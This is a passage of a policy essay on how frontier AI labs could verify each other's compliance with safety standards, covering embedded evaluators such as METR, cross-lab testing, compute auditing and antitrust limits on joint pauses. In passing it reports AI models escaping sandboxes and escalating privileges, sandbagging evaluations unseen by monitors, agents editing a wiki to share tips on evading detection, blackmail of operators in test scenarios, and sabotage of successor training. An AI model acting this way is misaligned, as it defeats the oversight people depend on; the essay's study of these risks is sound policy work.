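A fixed test gives every company the same questions and leaves little room to dispute the result, but it soon stops being informative. Astra's perfect score on one benchmark showed only that the benchmark had become too easy or that the model had seen the answers. A fixed score would also have missed most of what made Astra dangerous. On OpenAI's replacement test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It escaped the browser's isolation and ran commands on the computer, and in the operating system it turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

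A low score can also mislead. OpenAI found that when testers told Astra to do badly on an evaluation, the model could do so without the company's monitors noticing. Those results give no sign that Astra does this unprompted, but a standard that treats a low score as proof of safety would depend on models always performing as well as they can.

Expert judgement can deal with surprises, and Anthropic moved towards it in 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance. But Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Those assessments come from employees of a company that wants to release the model. Anthropic also concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, which is a serious problem for a standard that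 rivals have to share.

A standard could combine fixed tests with expert judgment. A bad result on a fixed test would automatically put a model in a higher tier. The company's own experts could also raise the tier, but only outside assessors could lower it, and they would have to publish their reasons. Companies would complain about false alarms, and some of those complaints would probably be fair, but companies would find it much harder to explain away an inconvenient result.

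### Models that never leave the company

If a standard applies only at release, a company can avoid it by keeping its strongest model in-house. It can use that model to do research and build the next one without ever submitting it for testing. Stricter release rules make this more attractive.

A model can cause harm even if it is never released outside the company. Anthropic expects that, in the near term, sabotage by misaligned AI will mostly be a concern in systems that major AI companies use heavily themselves. Such a system could manipulate the training of its successors and tamper with the evidence the company uses to judge their safety.

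For internal models, Anthropic relies mostly on disclosure. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed publicly. At a minimum, its regular risk reports must include any internal model that does large-scale research fully autonomously. But a model may have been in use for weeks before anyone outside the company reads about it. Anthropic must get an outside review if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the company has removed important information from the public report. It must also get one if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body that approves the choice of reviewers, asks for it. The reviewers can criticise Anthropic's decision but cannot block it.

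OpenAI's rules are stricter here, since they can require safeguards before large-scale internal use. But the July attack on Hugging Face began during a test, which a deployment rule might not cover. Axios reported that Anthropic later found its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of Astra to training and evaluation.

There are good reasons not to treat every internal use as a release. Labs train many versions of a model and have to run each one to find out what it does. Waiting for approval before each run would slow all their work, including safety research. Google also argues that background checks and limits on access are enough to stop its own staff from misusing models at the levels it has defined. Those measures are a reasonable safeguard against dishonest employees, but they don't address a model that misbehaves by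 itself, which is why Google has separate rules for misalignment.

A more workable rule would depend on what the model can access. A company could run early tests in strict isolation without seeking approval. It would need a completed safety evaluation before connecting the model to the internet or to its main codebase, and outside review before letting the model do research on its successor with little supervision. Amodei's five principles for legislation take a similar approach. Alongside risk assessments and testing, they include embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, both of which would apply to work done long before a release.

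## How companies could check that rivals comply

A company can buy access to a rival's model and start testing it on the day of release, but it can't see what the rival's staff did with the model in the months before, or whether the rival ran the tests it reported. Checks that reach further inside a company cost more, and most need that company's consent, but smaller penalties can then deter cheating.

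### What companies publish about themselves

Rivals can use system cards and risk reports with very little effort, because they only have to read them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, which reviews the 186-page report that Anthropic published in August 2026, praises the company for revealing much that it could have kept private. But his good opinion depends on Anthropic not "silently omitting the worst of it".

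Three METR researchers saw a fuller version of the same report and wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could veto or redact anything they wrote, but did neither. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low in mid-July. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and doubted that Anthropic's method would have reliably detected a high risk.

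The unpublished version also described past cases of worrying behaviour and how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading it, the reviewers thought two ways a model could sabotage safety research were more dangerous, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. A rival that read only the public version would have been too optimistic about both. The reviewers asked Anthropic to publish four of the points it had withheld.

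A careful outside review takes a lot of work. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, spent two months reviewing the chemical and biological sections of Anthropic's February report. It received 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 of its questions. Reviewers can also reject a company's reasoning. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the February report adequately supported the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

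### Tests by outsiders before release

Outside testers can use the model themselves, so they depend less on the company's word, though how much less varies. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tried before had failed. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities without writing more hard tasks. It still judged, partly from information that Anthropic supplied, that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

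METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days and could see the model's written reasoning. But most of METR's evidence came from Anthropic, which provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR took no payment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

A company needs to prove before a release that its model can't do something dangerous, but tests like these are much better at showing that a model can. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, has also pointed out that better surrounding software can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so a tester who examines only the model may underestimate the product. She also said that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

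Government institutes do similar work, but they don't compete with the labs and can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. In 2025 CAISI, the US institute, found two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI reported that the attack worked about half the time and said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

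Rivals learn little from most government tests because the testing institutes usually give detailed results only to the developer. Companies also have a new reason to be less open with CAISI, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which froze Anthropic's models in June. A lab that volunteers an alarming result could now have its product frozen for weeks.

### Rivals testing each other's models

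In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six were already on sale. Each company gave the other access through its API and relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models, so that the tests would better show how the models themselves behaved. Both published their findings on August 27.

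OpenAI asked the models factual questions designed to elicit made-up answers. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more mistakes. The Claude models were good at following the developer's instructions when a user's message conflicted with them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules.

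Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely than o3 or Anthropic's own models to help simulated users with harmful requests, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. Overall, it rated o3 at least as well aligned as its own models. Every model tested from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail its operator in artificial scenarios that gave it a motive and an opportunity.

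Each company published unflattering results about its own products, which makes the exercise more credible. But the companies designed their tests around their own models, so the comparisons were rough. Simulated scenarios also may not predict what a model does in real use, and the tests came too late to affect any release. To check compliance with a release standard, a company would have to give a competitor its unreleased model, which would give the competitor a good idea of what it was about to sell.

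Soon after the 2025 tests, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging that the team had broken terms against using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the cutoff was unrelated to the tests. There doesn't seem to have been a second public round, and SAFA's reported functions do not include one.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

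Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pace. In his September plan, they check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Amodei promised evaluators the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and the freedom to publish without its editorial control.

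The work began about a month later. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. Six METR employees got company computers, desks and the use of internal tools, according to 春夏冬. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks.

Anthropic still withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, the architecture of its models. Its reason for withholding the architecture is that evaluators also work with other companies and a leak would do a lot of damage, while architectural details rarely help to assess risk. The six METR staff members work under an enforceable contract, and METR keeps them apart from the rest of its staff.

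Anthropic gives evaluators one of three levels of access. At the lowest, an evaluator sees only what it needs to answer a narrow question and must get approval to publish. At the middle level, it sees more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can have certain categories of information removed. The top level, which only METR has so far, carries the same publishing rights but gives the evaluator nearly as much access as an employee.

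METR's right to publish is weaker than the September promise suggested. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories. METR is allowed to say publicly what access it had.

These limits began to matter three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider right than the one it had described in October. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, including one unfavorable to Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe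 but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic said the redactions removed secrets "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, but it makes an agreement among rivals harder, because the companies that most need to see the evidence are the ones Anthropic is withholding it from. They have to accept METR's judgement instead. That may be enough for a simple question, such as whether Anthropic ran a required test. It is much less satisfactory when METR and Anthropic's own researchers are unsure how to interpret the evidence, as they were with much of what was redacted.

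Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, because this would let other companies copy what works, bring in scientists with no stake in going faster, and expose evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly. Cotra also doubts that there is much to verify yet, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. On this view, evaluators should first investigate the risks as scientists and help write the standards they will later enforce. A release standard with fixed tests would be less vague than a promise to keep risk low.

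### How far the comparison with bank supervisors holds

Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, and the comparison describes their access well. A bank knows more about its own risks than outsiders do, so supervisors place staff inside the largest banks to learn of dangers before they harm the public.

The comparison with bank examiners fails because METR lacks their power. A bank can't expel its examiners, and their agency can order it to change, whereas METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. The blogger Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the comparison is so misleading that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight. Gyges also argues that METR, with about 35 employees, is too small to watch a company of thousands and is not independent of it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI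 companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

METR refuses cash from the labs but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges thinks could be worth millions of dollars. METR also received $10 million through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, had paid for that programme. Gyges suspects there was an understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits having no proof.

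The objection about power is stronger than the one about bias. METR's reviews have criticised Anthropic's methods, its monitoring and its interpretation of its own threshold, which an evaluator protecting its hosts would be unlikely to do. But Anthropic can ignore this criticism. Even legal power doesn't guarantee that problems get fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors when it collapsed in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. METR has one advantage over bank examiners. It can tell the public when a company doesn't act, while they must keep most of what they learn secret.

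Financial independence is a harder problem with Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic also recruited. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that owns no shares in the company and doesn't depend on it for money or operations, but Anthropic pays Accenture directly. It would prefer a pooled fund or government money, but neither exists. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators.

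Giving evaluators wider access also gives thieves another place to steal from. METR disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March 2026. It also disclosed that in May other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information. An evaluator with staff inside several labs would be a much more attractive target.

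### Audits of process

A process audit checks whether a company followed its rules. Auditors look at which version of a model the company tested, who approved it, and whether the monitoring was on. Before the July attack on Hugging Face, such an audit could have revealed that OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning was not running on the tests.

Auditors can also test a safeguard by attacking it. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. This kind of test gives rivals more useful information than a written promise to monitor, though this one shows only how the system performed during those three weeks.

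Auditors mostly see what the company records, so they can miss work that staff move to an unmonitored system. Monitoring may also become less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. SAFA plans to accredit auditors, which would help rivals trust one another's audits but wouldn't make a weak audit method reliable.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

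Companies already exchange some warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share information about exploitable flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to access models without authorisation, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum has described these categories but hasn't published the individual warnings, so outsiders can't tell how much its members exchange.

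These exchanges help companies protect themselves, but they are a poor way to catch a cheat because each company decides what to report. Nolan reported that researchers found OpenAI had kept quiet about an incident before the Hugging Face attack, when its agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used the site to swap tips on evading detection. Cotra writes that companies have tried sharing safety evidence privately and found it very difficult. They mostly learn about each other's work from publications.

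Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. They know about informal decisions that no auditor would find in a file, and they far outnumber evaluators. But they can lose their careers for speaking out. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. California's SB 53 now protects some employees who report serious dangers, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

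Some public warnings are about a company's strategy rather than a broken rule. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. His opinion is informed, but a standards body could do much less with it than with a report that a named model had not been given a required test. Embedded evaluators may make such reports easier, because an employee can mention a problem to an evaluator on site without going to a journalist.

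### Why a slowdown is harder to check than a test

Anthropic has promised not to start pretraining its next model until January. An evaluator could confirm this from Anthropic's computer records. Confirming that progress had slowed would be much harder, because researchers can spend the delay finding a more efficient way to train the model.

Algorithmic efficiency is improving quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale and used it to estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated that the computing power needed to match an existing level of capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The gap between these estimates shows how uncertain the measurement is. Suppose an agreement caps every training run at 10<sup>26</sup> operations.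 At the sixfold rate, a company could comply with the cap and, a year later, get results that would previously have taken 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

That cap would not have affected most of Anthropic's recent models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier. SB 53 uses the same threshold to define a frontier model. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities, although computing power is still "perhaps the most important resource" for research.

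*backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon be enough. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text at the end of pretraining. Labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve, but saw three problems with using loss as a limit. The first is that loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it learns by trial and reward. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026)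 gives the figures he used for this point.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before o1 and o3, which are more capable. Companies could also change their measured loss by training differently or reformatting the test. A limit could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Each lab calculates loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare only how fast each lab's loss falls.

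Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic had already proposed that evaluators track this speedup, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that AI led 26% of the company's research and development in August and did none of it fully autonomously. But two companies could easily disagree about what counts as AI "leading" a project.

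Auditors can more easily check how a company divides its computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want each company to log every job it runs, including the hours of chip time and details such as who ran it, the model used and the purpose. The company would then publish the share of its computing power that goes to making models more capable. In their example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%, and serving customers then takes up 51%.

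They don't think basic logs could verify a slowdown, because a company under pressure would find ways to disguise research as something else. They argue that additional auditing could keep the error at about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. The auditors would also have to agree on which research makes models more capable, and a lot of safety research does that too.

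## What competition law allows rivals to agree

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX's AI business in a federal court in California. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money. They object to rivals making that decision together, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for rules.

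A release standard could therefore satisfy engineers and inspectors and still be something that a company's lawyers advise it not to sign.

### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US law against cartels, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". A company that delays its own model over safety concerns does not break Section 1, because it has made no agreement with another company. A rival that sees the delay and independently decides to wait does not break it either. The race to the top is therefore legally safe as long as each company makes its own decisions.

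An agreement doesn't have to be written or secret. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, with all eight names on it, demanding minimum ticket prices at other cinemas. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court found an illegal agreement without proof that the distributors had talked to one another, because each knew the plan involved the others and joined in. Similar behaviour alone doesn't prove an agreement, since companies facing the same conditions often make the same choice.

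The subscribers' case relies mainly on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals. This somewhat resembles the cinema letter, since Amodei was inviting rivals to do something together. But saying that a slowdown would be good is not a promise to slow down, and Altman and Musk set no speed or date in their replies that day. On that evidence the case looks weak. The delays that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on November 30 give the subscribers more to ask about, because by then the two companies were working together on a standards body. Nothing public shows that they coordinated the delays.

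### Why a joint delay looks like a cartel

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the companies' reasons. These include agreements to fix prices and agreements to limit output, because companies that jointly sell less can charge more.

Suppose two labs each plan to release a better model in March, mostly because each fears the other will, but they agree to wait until June. For three months, customers pay the same price for older models, and neither lab loses customers to the other. The labs may spend that time on safety tests, but the effect on customers is much the same as if they had delayed only to avoid competing.

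Felstead, in a Lawfare article on agreed pauses, quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn output limits among competitors without weighing their effects. The case itself is less discouraging. The Court did weigh the effects of the limit in question, a cap on televised college football games, because a sports league can't exist without some rules among competitors. It still struck the cap down. Labs could argue that safe frontier models also need some shared rules, but they already sell models without them.

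### Safety as a defence

The main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics stopped engineers from competing on price for a job. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It did not have to decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous, because Congress had already chosen competition, and companies may not overrule that choice by private agreement.

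The labs are left to argue, more narrowly, that a standard makes competition work better. Customers who can compare test results can choose a safer product, and some may buy only once they trust the tests. This argument works well for common tests but poorly for a pause, because most of the people a pause protects are not customers. Felstead suggests that courts might be more lenient with AI because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. That is possible, but courts have the most trouble counting benefits to outsiders in competition cases.

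In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over a joint programme on pollution controls. The carmakers had shared research and patents since the 1950s. The government alleged that they used the programme to avoid competing, partly by agreeing not to install new devices before set dates. They settled that year without admitting anything, and accepted a court order that barred them from conspiring to hold back such devices. No court ruled on the facts, so the case set no precedent, but it shows that officials can treat a joint delay of technology as a violation even when companies say it serves the public. An AI lab could fairly answer that the carmakers were accused of delaying a remedy for pollution, while it wants to delay a technology that is itself hazardous.

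*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) is more useful to anyone designing a standards body. A private association wrote an electrical code that many states and cities adopted as law. When the association considered approving plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires, makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join and vote against it, and the proposal failed by four votes. Allied Tube, one of the steel conduit makers, argued that it had only been trying to influence the government, which rivals may legally do together. The Supreme Court disagreed because the association was private and its members had commercial interests in the result. It added that standards can greatly help competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure keeps interested members from biasing the process. A small group of leading labs that writes rules for everyone else would have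 trouble meeting those conditions.

### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". It allows an exception if an agreement produces technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. US labs that sell in Europe have to comply with Article 101.

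In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although all three could have done so. The companies had not fixed prices. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the arrangement. The Commission accepted some of their other technical cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid.

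The European Commission had been more lenient in 1999, when it allowed washing-machine makers to jointly stop selling their least energy-efficient models. It counted lower electricity bills and environmental gains as benefits. A minimum safety standard is closer to this agreement, which removed bad products from the market. A limit on how fast labs may improve their models is uncomfortably close to the diesel agreement, which kept good products from getting better.

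### Five agreements, from the safest to the riskiest

No court has ruled on any of these agreements between AI labs, so the order is a judgement about US law as it stands.

1. Common test methods carry the least risk. Companies that use the same tests can still release whatever they like, and customers get results they can compare. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, told US officials that coordination on standards and safety testing often helps competition. Trouble could start if the tests favoured one member's products or if outsiders couldn't use them.

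2. Sharing incident reports is a little riskier. Explaining how an agent escaped from a sandbox rarely helps anyone raise prices. But the Justice Department's position is that exchanging information can be a violation by itself, as Madhavi Singh points out on the competition-policy site ProMarket. A report about an unreleased model could also tell rivals what is coming and when. Companies can reduce the risk by leaving out product plans and sending reports through a third party.

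3. Common thresholds are riskier again, even if each company still decides what to do when a model crosses one. Once rivals agree on what counts as too dangerous, each can guess fairly well when the others will hold back. The largest labs could also choose a line that they can afford to meet and smaller ones can't.

4. A joint promise not to release a model until it meets a safety threshold carries serious risk, because each company gives up a decision it used to make alone. A court could well call that a limit on output. The best defence is that the promise concerns quality, affects only models that fail, and ends for each company as soon as it fixes its model.

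5. A joint limit on the pace of development carries the most risk. It holds back safe and dangerous models alike, and it succeeds only if the companies produce less than they would have in competition. Even Amodei wrote that some of the coordination that would help with pacing is legally difficult and needs government support.

Most of the functions reported for SAFA are at the legally safer end of this list. Competition law may be one reason they don't include a power to block releases.

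OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with a careful rival and start assisting it. In an earlier Lawfare article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) identifies a possible problem with this promise. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but assisting the rival would presumably require the rival's consent, so carrying out the promise might create an illegal agreement between the two companies.

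### What makes a pause work also makes it risky

Felstead's article on pauses examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, labs test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a lab whose model fails stops work on it. Other labs hear about the failure and stop developing similar models. Work resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger and the models meet set safety thresholds.

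The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit themselves. If each lab decides separately whether to pause, the risk is low, but the labs are unlikely to all pause. If the labs sign a contract with one another, a court could condemn it outright. In a middle option, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

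Rivals will trust a pause only if it includes firm commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties. Those are also the best evidence a plaintiff could have that an agreement exists. A vague understanding would be harder to prove in court, but it would do little to stop a lab from releasing a finished model.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of competition experts about an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption for the labs but thought official guidance would help. Several believed courts could handle genuine safety cooperation under the rule of reason. One cited the "long history" of industries that set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that the engineers' case may rule out weighing safety against competition at all, which is close to Felstead's reading.

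Felstead doesn't want a general exemption either. He and the more relaxed experts disagree about how likely a court is to condemn an agreed pause without weighing its effects. His caution seems justified for a contract that stops all frontier development, but the more relaxed experts have a good case when a standard holds back only models that fail a published test, provided that outsiders help to write the test.

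### Legal risk and the fear of it

A company's lawyers may worry even about an agreement that would hold up in court. Plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, state attorneys general can sue regardless of the federal government's position, and a case can last for years. A researcher who wants to warn a counterpart at another lab today can't wait for a lawyer to assess these risks.

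Some evidence suggests that fear of antitrust law has stopped useful conversations. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites testimony by Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum. He said its members had to be "fairly conservative" even in discussing how to detect distillation, which is training a model on a rival model's answers. Because of antitrust concerns, they had not discussed how to counter it at all. The US agencies had made matters worse in December 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had been in place since 2000.

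But the labs have cooperated when they wanted to. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, from unnamed sources, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. This fits Meserole's testimony, which was about countering distillation. So the labs cooperated early on a problem that costs them money. OpenAI and Anthropic had also tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption, but only models already on sale. Felstead thinks fear of regulators may explain that limit, but reluctance to show a competitor their next products would explain it too.

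Competition law is probably an excuse when a company cites it to explain why it hasn't taken a safety step it could take alone. Such steps include publishing an incident, giving evaluators access, monitoring internal agents more closely and holding back a model. But a joint limit on pace carries a real legal risk, and a company that delays alone may lose customers.

Altman conceded much of this in September when he said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". That is too harsh given the law on pauses, but it is fair to suspect a company that cites antitrust law to explain everything it hasn't done.

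Officials were suspicious too. In April, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be an AI "giant" but didn't want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration" (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). Three days after Amodei's essay, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) noted that this was his personal opinion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. Amodei's essay had asked only for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds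 of safety conversations".

### Advance review, guidance and existing statutes

A company can request a business review, which asks the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement. Singh recommends one for Project Glasswing, the group of more than 40 companies to which Anthropic gave early access to Mythos so they could fix security flaws. She worries that members gain an advantage over competitors outside the group, and thinks a review could limit what members share and for how long. She adds that the department answered quickly when medical suppliers wanted to work together during the COVID-19 pandemic.

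*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* objects that reviews often take months. That is too slow for a newly discovered security flaw, but acceptable for a standards body that will take months to set up anyway. A bigger limitation is that a favourable letter does not bind customers or states, or stop the department from acting later.

New guidelines would apply to more companies at once. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on replacing the guidelines they had withdrawn. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to include safe harbours, which describe conduct that officials promise not to challenge, for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Ferguson may be more open to this than his remarks on exemptions suggest, since he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines. But guidelines wouldn't have prevented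 the subscribers' lawsuit.

Two existing statutes offer protection in court. One, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, guarantees that judges will weigh a qualifying joint research project under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. Companies have to notify the government of a defined project, so the act suits a joint laboratory better than a phone call between researchers. It also excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not cover a pause. Felstead suggests amending it to allow restrictions tied to specific safety risks, under a transparent process with a time limit and review.

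Congress extended similar protection to standards bodies in 2004. To qualify, a body needs open participation, a balance of interests, fair procedures, a way to appeal and decisions by consensus. The protection covers the body but not the companies that take part in it, so a lab could still face triple damages for what it agreed to there.

### The 2026 bill

The proposed U.S. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would go much further. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, and a bipartisan pair introduced it in the House. It follows a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Officials had said in 2014 that antitrust law should not prevent such sharing, but Congress found that companies also needed a statute.

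The bill covers six kinds of risk, including help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and AI that dangerously improves itself. Companies could exchange information about these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI if they first sent the Justice Department written notice naming the risk and the planned restriction. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any part of their conduct with another purpose was insubstantial. The department could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to make the risks worse.

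All five agreements in the ranking could qualify, even a limit on pace. But the purpose test would be hard to meet for a limit on pace, because a company that is behind gains commercially from any delay, whatever its motives. Companies would also have to argue their case after being sued, so the bill would reduce the legal risk of a joint delay without removing it.

The bill's safeguards also have gaps. Companies must notify the department but don't need its approval. The notices would stay secret, so customers might never learn why a product was late, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay. This falls short of the transparent, time-limited process that Felstead proposed. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* considers abuse of the bill "highly unlikely", but its authors advised the sponsors on the text through the Law Reform Institute. Most of the concern would be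 answered if each notice were published once the danger had passed and every delay expired unless the companies renewed it.

Senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Opposition was strong, and Republican Senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption.

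### A government order

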